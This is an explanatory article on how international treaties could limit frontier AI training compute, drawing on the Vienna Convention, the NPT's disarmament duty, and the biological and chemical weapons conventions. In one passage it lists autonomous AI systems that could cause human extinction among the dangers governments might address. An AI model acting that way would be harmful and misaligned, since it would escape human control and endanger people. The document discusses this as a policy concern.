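# Multilateral treaty formats for limiting frontier AI capabilities

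## What a duty to limit AI would be in treaty law

A treaty to limit frontier AI would be an agreement under international law in which states promise to keep the most capable AI systems below some agreed level. As of late 2026 no such treaty exists, though researchers have published proposals and governments have begun to discuss AI at the United Nations and in talks between the United States and China. Even if every government accepted that advanced AI must be limited, they would still have to work out what to sign and how to tell when a state had broken it. States have faced the same problem with warships, nuclear tests, poison gas and the chemicals that destroy ozone. A common reading of that history is that duties on all states fail unless the leading powers first settle terms between themselves.

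"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training that produces them. In training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Training compute is an attractive quantity to limit by treaty because chips and data centres are physical objects that can be counted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap, which limits the training compute that any one model may use.

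Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a compute cap, even one set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. A fixed cap will restrain capability less each year after signing, so a treaty that uses compute to limit capability needs a way to change the cap later.

Some of the pressure for a limit now comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Finke lists the dangers that governments might have in mind: autonomous AI systems that could cause human extinction, military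 AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics, and mass unemployment. States could agree on a limit without agreeing on which of these dangers it is meant to address, but they would then struggle to agree on when to lift it.

A duty to limit AI would require very few states to change what they do. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and their home governments have the power to slow AI down.

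### From negotiation to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty about how to make treaties. Many of its rules are defaults that negotiators can replace with their own, and several of these defaults would work badly for a limit on AI.

Negotiation ends with adoption, which settles the wording. By default, every state that took part in drawing up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. Some conferences work by consensus, so any participant can block the text by objecting. Adoption does not bind any state to follow the treaty, so if a two-thirds majority adopted a compute cap over the protest of every state that trains frontier models, those states would remain free to exceed it.

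The next step is signature. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government could be accused of violating this duty if it signed a compute cap and then, before ratifying, rushed to train a model using ten times the permitted compute.

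A state ratifies a treaty to give its consent internationally, generally after obtaining whatever approval its own constitution requires. A state that took no part in the negotiation can accede instead, which has the same legal effect. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes accession as accepting an offer to join a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. When ratifying or acceding, a state may also try to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes some provision for itself. A state could plausibly seek one for military models. The United Nations convention permits reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they contradict its object and purpose. If few states negotiated the treaty and each consented only because all would apply the whole text, the convention requires every party to accept the reservation.

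Even then the treaty may bind no one, because it still has to enter into force. The entry-into-force clause sets which states, or how many, must ratify first. Without such a clause, all the negotiating states must consent, so one state can block it. If drafters of an AI limit accept any forty ratifications, the treaty may enter into force quickly but without any state that owns the relevant chips. They could avoid this by naming the states that matter in the clause, but each of those states would then have a veto.

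Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. It does not bind states that have not consented. Even if 190 states ratified a compute cap, it would not bind a United States or a China that stayed out, unless the rule became customary law, which binds states without a signature. By default, an amendment likewise binds only the parties that accept it. This matters because a compute cap may need to be lowered to stay effective. If the parties voted to lower it, some might keep the old cap, leaving two limits under the same treaty. Drafters can avoid this by giving some body the power to adjust the cap, but states have to agree to that in advance.

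Withdrawal follows the treaty's own clause if it has one. If it has none, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an AI treaty. The paper assumes a pact among NATO members and China, and uses a scenario in which a non-member suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build the data centre. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would need to be free of the treaty's limits by the time the non-member finished. Four months is short but not unusually so, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. The drawback is that no party can be sure the others will remain bound for more than four months ahead.

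The United Nations convention also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this would likely apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. This looks doubtful, because the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and any negotiator who had thought about outsiders would have foreseen this one. An express withdrawal clause covering this case would be safer.

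### Trying and achieving

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, under which a state must make an effort, from obligations of result, under which it must bring something about. Here is an invented AI clause of each kind, the obligation of conduct first:

> Each Party shall take all feasible measures to prevent the development of AI systems whose capabilities endanger international security.

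> Each Party shall ensure that no AI model trained on its territory uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

If a government passes a law and funds an inspectorate, but a company on its territory trains a dangerous system anyway, the government may well have complied with the clause on feasible measures. An accuser would first have to win an argument about what endangers international security, then show that the government could have done more. Under the FLOP clause, a single training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a breach however hard the government tried to prevent it. The dispute would then be about verification, the means by which parties check on each other. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article that proposes AI agents built to refuse actions that would break a treaty, counts intrusive monitoring among the main hurdles for any agreement on advanced AI, because inspections can expose information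 that states want to keep secret.

Whether a treaty obligation requires a result or only conduct is separate from how precise it is. "The Parties shall bring about a world free of dangerous AI" is an obligation of result, but nobody could say when a state had broken it. "The Parties shall meet every January" requires only conduct, and compliance is easy to check. For an AI limit, precision matters more than whether the obligation is one of result or conduct. A general duty states an aim, such as disarmament, without fixing amounts or dates. A binding limit sets a number, a date or a defined ban that is specific enough for others to identify a breach.

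### What a duty to negotiate requires

States that cannot agree on a numerical limit may still agree to negotiate one. A duty to negotiate is a legal obligation to hold talks in good faith towards a stated aim. It has some substance, because states have sued each other over it. Most of the law on this duty comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states.

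*North Sea Continental Shelf*, which the ICJ decided in 1969, was a dispute between West Germany and its neighbours Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a line equidistant from the coasts, which would have left Germany with a small share because its coast curves inwards. Talks in 1965 and 1966 failed. The court held that the parties had to negotiate with a view to agreement, not merely go through a formal process. Negotiations had to be "meaningful", which ruled out a party insisting on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". The earlier talks had not met this standard, even though Denmark and the Netherlands had refused to compromise because they sincerely believed that the law already required the equidistant line. The court sent all three states back to negotiate.

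The ICJ's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) contains the fullest list of what good faith requires in negotiations. Greece and its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, had agreed in 1995 to negotiate over the neighbour's name, and Greece accused it of doing so in bad faith. Drawing on earlier cases, the court held that states fail to negotiate in good faith if they refuse to contemplate any change of position, break off communications or cause delay without justification, or disregard agreed procedures. Each side must also pay reasonable regard to the other's interests. An accuser needs "clear and convincing evidence" of bad faith, and the failure of the talks is not enough. Sixteen years had passed without agreement, and leaders on both sides had made inflexible speeches. The court still rejected Greece's accusation, because its neighbour had also shown flexibility by being willing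 to put one compromise name to a referendum.

Bolivia v. Chile concerned whether a duty to negotiate existed at all. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and the two governments discussed Bolivian access to the Pacific intermittently for about a century. In a 1975 declaration, both presidents committed themselves to continue a dialogue on the matter (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018*, 2018). Bolivia argued that these exchanges legally obliged Chile to negotiate, but the court rejected the claim (Gurmendi Dunkelberg, *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*, 2019). Under the test in the ICJ's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), a duty depends on whether the terms used, the subject and the conditions of the talks show that the parties intended to bind themselves legally. Negotiating does not in itself create a duty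 to continue. One judge objected to "excessive formalism" in a dissent and raised the cumulative effect of the exchanges (ICJ, 2018), but diplomats have to plan around the majority's view. All 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and committed themselves to greater cooperation on AI, but under this test a promise to cooperate would probably not oblige any of them to negotiate a limit.

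Where a duty to negotiate exists, it normally does not require states to reach agreement. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held this in 1931, and later judges have repeated it. The duty is limited because treaties rest on consent, and a court that punished failure to agree would have to decide which government should have given way, in effect writing the terms itself. The ICJ noted in 2018, however, that states can bind themselves "to achieve a precise result", and gave as its example the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had read that way in a 1996 advisory opinion.

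For AI, the ordinary duty is weak in two respects. First, none of these standards requires a state to pause development of its technology during the talks, and sixteen years of fruitless talks can be compatible with good faith. By the estimate Finke uses, the United States leads China in AI models by about seven months. Second, the remedies are limited. A court can order more talks, and one party's proven bad faith can justify the other in treating itself as released from its own obligation, but that release is little use to a government that wanted a limit on AI.

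### Five formats, and what counts as a stall

A duty to limit AI could take any of five forms that states have tried with other technologies.

- A duty to negotiate commits the parties to talks towards a stated aim and leaves every number to the outcome. The disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example.
- A framework convention sets aims and institutions straight away and leaves specific limits to protocols, later treaties that each state decides separately whether to join. Governments took this route for the ozone layer and the climate.
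- A small-group treaty starts among the few states that hold most of the technology, and others may accede afterwards on terms they did not write. Three nuclear powers began the test ban of 1963 this way.
- A closed treaty with numbers has a fixed list of parties and gives each of them a quantity, as the naval powers did for battleships in 1922.
- A ban adopted by a willing majority is a prohibition that its supporters vote through and bring into force among themselves, whether or not the states that hold the technology take part. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is one.

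A duty stalls when it leads to no binding limit, or to one that never enters into force for the states that hold the technology. A duty that produces a ban with a hundred parties has therefore stalled if none of those states join, whatever the ban's effect on public opinion. If a limit takes twenty years but then binds those states, the duty was slow but did not stall. While talks continue, any judgment that a duty has stalled is provisional.

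## The duty to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VI of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest existing model for a general duty to reduce a dangerous capability. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors verify their compliance. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise by every party to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Talks among all the parties have never produced a limit on any of the five arsenals. The limits that did exist came from treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026.

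### How Article VI got its wording

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT. They co-chaired the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva and submitted identical drafts to it on 24 August 1967. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which was not binding.

The committee's eight non-aligned members had asked for more. In a memorandum of August 1966 they called for tangible steps by the nuclear powers, such as a ban on all nuclear tests and a freeze on stocks of weapons. In September 1967 the ambassador of Mexico, one of the eight, proposed a treaty article to this end. Under Jorge Castañeda's proposal, each nuclear-weapon state would negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards agreements on a full test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles and the removal of weapons and their delivery systems from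 national arsenals. India and Brazil thought even this did not go far enough.

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects declassified American telegrams that show how the two superpowers loosened the text. The US delegation disliked the phrase "all speed" because other states could use it at later conferences to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their duty. Its negotiator, Adrian Fisher, told allies that a list of measures was undesirable because Washington and Moscow could never agree on one. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, was more relaxed, saying that the two countries would "be negotiating here for many years" anyway and that an article recognising this would do no harm.

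The Americans wanted the article to mention verification. The Soviets objected that the word would arouse suspicion among the states the article was supposed to please, so the Americans settled for "effective measures". The negotiators also left out the word "nuclear" before "disarmament" because the United States, which relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces, would not endorse nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament. When the revised draft appeared in January 1968, Alva Myrdal of Sweden complained that the duty had become considerably weaker. She asked the negotiators to restore "nuclear" and add the words "at an early date". The United States agreed to win the votes of non-aligned states, and the Soviet Union followed in March.

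*Selected key documents from UK state papers* notes that Article VI caused British diplomats little concern compared with nuclear sharing in NATO and the rules on inspection. In the American telegrams, too, both superpowers treated the article mainly as a way to gain support for the rest of the treaty. They could concede it once it contained no list of disarmament measures and no deadline. It did not win over India, which refused to sign.

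### What the words require

Article VI is a single sentence that starts with "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", which puts the duty on all 191 parties, including those with no nuclear weapons to give up. Mexico's draft had named only the nuclear-weapon states. The broader wording makes it easier for each of those five states to blame the others when disarmament stalls.

The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith", which leaves them free to build more warheads in the meantime, although a build-up might be evidence of bad faith. The negotiations must concern "effective measures", but the article names none, so no party can claim that the lack of a particular measure is a violation.

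"At an early date" applies to "cessation of the nuclear arms race" but, on a plain reading, not to nuclear disarmament, which comes next and has no date attached. The last subject for talks is a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would also cover conventional forces. According to Burr, policymakers in both capitals considered that goal virtually impossible to negotiate. Nuclear-weapon states have at times argued that nuclear disarmament must wait for it, which would mean waiting indefinitely. The wording does not support this argument, because it lists the general treaty as a separate subject.

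Article VI therefore combines a duty to negotiate with a general duty, and a state accused of breaching it could usually cite some proposal it had made in its defense.

### The duty in court

The International Court of Justice gave Article VI a stronger reading in its advisory opinion of July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court split seven to seven on the central part of its answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen judges agreed, on a point the Assembly had not asked about, that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Timerbaev (2020), a former Soviet diplomat who had worked on the NPT, stressed the duty to conclude negotiations when he reported the opinion.

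This goes well beyond an ordinary duty to negotiate, but its practical force is limited. Advisory opinions do not bind states, the court set no deadline, and no state can conclude an agreement alone. A government can say that talks have not finished, or that conditions for starting them are not yet right, without clearly contradicting the court.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, asked the court to enforce the duty in April 2014, filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to appear. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them rested on customary law.

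On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without ruling on whether anyone had broken the duty. It held that it lacked jurisdiction because no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. For a dispute to exist, each respondent must have known, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands had made its clearest accusation at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, but against nuclear-armed states in general, and Britain had not attended. The judges voted nine to seven on this point in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president decided it with a casting vote.

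A future applicant could satisfy this test by sending each government a formal letter of complaint before filing. Judge Peter Tomka's objection would be harder to meet. He thought a dispute with Britain did exist, but he voted against hearing the case because the court could not judge one state's part in negotiations that depend on other nuclear powers who were absent. Britain protected itself on similar grounds in 2017, when it excluded nuclear disarmament from the cases it would accept unless the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states also took part. A duty to negotiate AI limits would be open to the same objection, because states can perform it only together.

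### The treaties that had numbers

Washington and Moscow agreed on numerical arms limits while Article VI was in force, but their talks did not originate with the article. An official history of the US arms control agency at the LBJ Library (2025) dates the American effort to open strategic arms talks to 1966 and 1967, and Mexico proposed its amendment only in September 1967. On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two countries would hold such talks.

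| Treaty and year of signature | Limit | Main means of checking | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, at roughly 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; later one site | Satellites | US withdrawal, 2002 |
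| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001 | US withdrawal, 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | On-site inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

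Each of these is a binding limit. Inspection became much more intrusive over time. In the 1970s, each side monitored the other by satellite. Under the INF Treaty, each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory on the other's territory. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under that treaty.

New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia offered to keep to the ceilings for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept the offer and called for a new treaty that would include China. The State Department's Thomas DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as reported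 in IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026).

China has refused. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February 2026 and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by Fakti.bg (2026). By June, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating with each other to limit or reduce their arsenals (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a successor should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

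On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Bilateral arms control between the United States and Russia has also stalled, at least for now. It worked while both governments accepted that two parties were enough. The United States no longer accepts this and wants China to join, but China sees little reason to limit its much smaller arsenal.

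### The review conferences

NPT parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The states without nuclear weapons had some leverage at first, because the treaty had an initial term of 25 years and the parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

The 2000 review conference came closest to turning Article VI into specific commitments. All parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed on 13 practical steps, which included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. The steps also called for a test ban treaty to enter into force, for talks on fissile material to finish within five years, and for the United States and Russia to preserve the ABM Treaty. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia then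 abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement on deeper cuts that the 13 steps had also endorsed. The test ban is still not in force, and the fissile material talks remain stalled. None of this broke the law, because a review conference's final document carries political weight but is not legally binding.

The 2005 review conference failed, but the 2010 conference agreed on a plan of 64 actions. The next three failed. In 2015 the United States blocked the outcome over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Elbahtimy (2026) observes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three review conferences had never before failed in a row.

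The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May. The final draft contained the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision. An attempt to save only the paragraphs on improving the review process also failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

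In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that they should not focus on such issues. Because the conferences work by consensus, one such dispute can block the whole text, whatever the parties think about disarmament. Taking Iran off the agenda might not have prevented a deadlock, though, since Chatham House lists other disputes that were close to surfacing, including those over North Korea and Ukraine.

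The disarmament text had already lost most of its content before the deadlock. The first draft mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and moratoriums on producing fissile material. All of these were gone from the last version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft asked the five nuclear-weapon states for "constructive dialogue", which it said could help future arms control discussions. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing one another over nuclear testing and build-ups.

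Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded governments that the treaty's legal obligations still apply without an outcome document. The next review conference is due in 2031. Frustration with Article VI had already helped build support for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### What reduced the arsenals

Historians estimate that the world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the NPT entered into force. The total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to about 55,000 by 1991. In January 2025 it was 12,241, of which the United States and Russia held 90%, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

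Nuclear arsenals kept growing for more than a decade after SALT I. The agreement froze missile launchers but did not count warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. This history does not fit well with the simple reading that Article VI achieved little and the bilateral treaties were what restrained arsenals. Even a binding limit between the right parties will fail to restrain a capability if it caps the wrong quantity. As algorithms improve, a compute cap could fail in the same way.

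The steepest cuts also came without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and he called on Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two governments signed no agreement on these cuts, and neither could inspect the other's compliance. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992, before START I entered into force in December 1994.

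START I and New START also did not limit much of each country's arsenal. New START capped deployed long-range weapons at 1,550 warheads per country, and both countries kept thousands more in storage or for short-range use.

The end of the Cold War explains much of this. Once the two governments stopped expecting to fight each other, they had less use for tens of thousands of warheads and found it easier to sign treaties and to make cuts without them. Treaties and cuts would then occur together even if the treaties had no effect. The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of the treaties from that of better relations, because relations improved in the same years that the treaties multiplied.

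Still, the treaties probably had some effect. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles, and its inspections gave each side reason to believe that the other's cuts were real. New START offers a limited test, because relations soured badly after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but both countries still met the treaty's ceilings by the 2018 deadline. They may simply not have wanted more weapons, but each at least had reliable figures for the other's deployed forces.

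The 1991 announcements are also weaker evidence against bilateralism than they first appear. Bush's cuts were legally unilateral, but he made them hoping for a matching response and got one, which makes them an informal bilateral arrangement. The record supports the view that reductions depended on an understanding between Washington and Moscow, though it gives less support to the view that this understanding had to be a treaty.

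### The duty not to acquire weapons

The NPT's multilateral duty under Article II did not stall. It bars states without nuclear weapons from making or otherwise acquiring them, and Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts. A breach of these articles is much easier to identify than a breach of Article VI.

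In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined, and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

The treaty is only one reason that most of its members have no nuclear weapons. Many never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave way to American pressure. But inspections gave neighbours who might otherwise have armed against each other a way to check that the other was not building a bomb, and no bilateral treaty could have done that for almost every country in the world.

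This success is only a partial exception to the claim that leading powers must settle terms first. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) describes how Washington and Moscow decided between them Articles I and II, the core bans on transferring and acquiring weapons. Those terms restrained other states but did not limit the two powers' own arsenals. If AI followed the same pattern, the United States and China would find it easier to agree on keeping frontier systems from other countries than on limiting their own. Other governments might then react as India did in 1968.

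North Korea showed how a member could escape the duty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that American officials had worried early on that a state might come close to building a weapon while in the treaty and then leave. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A bilateral deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium programme for eight years.

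That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and claimed that only one day remained of its earlier notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the official count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

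## Biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 also contains a duty to negotiate. It bans biological weapons outright, and in Article IX each party "undertakes to continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on a ban on chemical weapons. Like Article VI of the NPT, Article IX sets no deadline, but it led to a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The CWC binds both the United States and Russia, which together held more than nine-tenths of all declared chemical weapons.

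### Why biological weapons came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and stockpile them. In the 1960s governments disagreed over whether a single stronger treaty should ban both. On 10 July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union replied in September with a draft covering both, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race.

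The United States sided with Britain, and the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* sets out the American argument. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them to deter a chemical attack. Those states would not give up their stocks without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Biological weapons posed fewer such problems, so the Americans saw no reason to delay a ban on them.

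On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced all biological warfare and confined American work to defensive research. His advisers saw little military value in weapons that act slowly and spread unpredictably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

The talks stayed deadlocked until 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. American and Soviet negotiators then worked out a common text, as they had for the NPT, and submitted identical drafts on 5 August. The UN General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. China had taken no part in the talks and called the convention a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons. Article IX was a concession to the states that had wanted a single treaty.

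### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the BWC bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state that grows tonnes of it without a medical need is in breach. The article lists no agents, so it also covers pathogens discovered or engineered since 1972.

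Other parties can identify a breach only if they know what a state holds and why. The BWC gives them no way to find out, because it requires no declarations and provides no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Britain's draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, but the American and Soviet text omitted this.

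The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so the ban could not start without the two superpowers. It entered into force in March 1975, and parties had nine months to destroy their stocks. American departments certified that they had complied by the end of December.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile expanding its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a breach but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin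 admitted to it in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before foreign inspectors had entered any Russian military laboratory.

Once the superpowers agreed, they had a text for the Biological Weapons Convention within months, but the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. It also changed little for the United States, since Nixon had already given up biological weapons. Still, a treaty with inspections was probably not achievable in 1972, because Moscow resisted intrusive inspection on its territory until the mid-1980s.

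The BWC has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. CBW Events' daily reports on the current talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), credit the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This claim is plausible but hard to test, because most armies had little use for such weapons anyway.

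### The attempt to add inspections

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to add the verification measures it lacked. A group of experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and the BWC Special Conference (1994) considered its report. The experts had left open technical questions about the identity, types and quantities of agents, on which Article I depends, so they had not settled what an inspector should measure.

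Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to the BWC began in 1995. The negotiators borrowed heavily from the CWC, and their drafts provided for a conference of parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. States would declare relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit them and investigate suspicious sites. Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed. In a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), brackets surrounded the whole duty to make a first declaration, with further brackets inside around the 60-day deadline, the organisation that would receive the declaration and the word "verification".

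In early 2001, states still disagreed over export controls and the scope of visits, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. That July, the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text. Its delegation argued that the inspections would expose defensive research and trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiations.

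The objection about cheating had some merit. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. The United States did not offer a stronger inspection system to replace the protocol.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the BWC. The group's mandate, quoted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allows for "possible legally-binding measures" but again requires consensus. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text of the group's report.

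The talks are further from an inspection system than that figure makes them sound. Delegates are negotiating the terms of a further working group that would discuss verification. One proposal, recorded in a United Nations transcript, would have this group discuss banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. These topics include the questions that the experts left open in the 1990s.

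In August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements, while India wanted any verification to apply equally to all parties. CBW Events reports that Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The chairman put aside a dispute over whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology also remained deeply contested. The working group has scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

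### From Article IX to a chemical treaty

Article IX of the BWC had little effect by itself for more than a decade. It was narrower than Article VI of the NPT, because it covered one class of weapons and specified the measures to negotiate: a ban on development, production and stockpiling, and the destruction of existing stocks. The BWC also required its review conference to examine progress in the chemical talks. This kept the subject on the agenda, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated bilaterally from 1976 to 1980 without reaching agreement.

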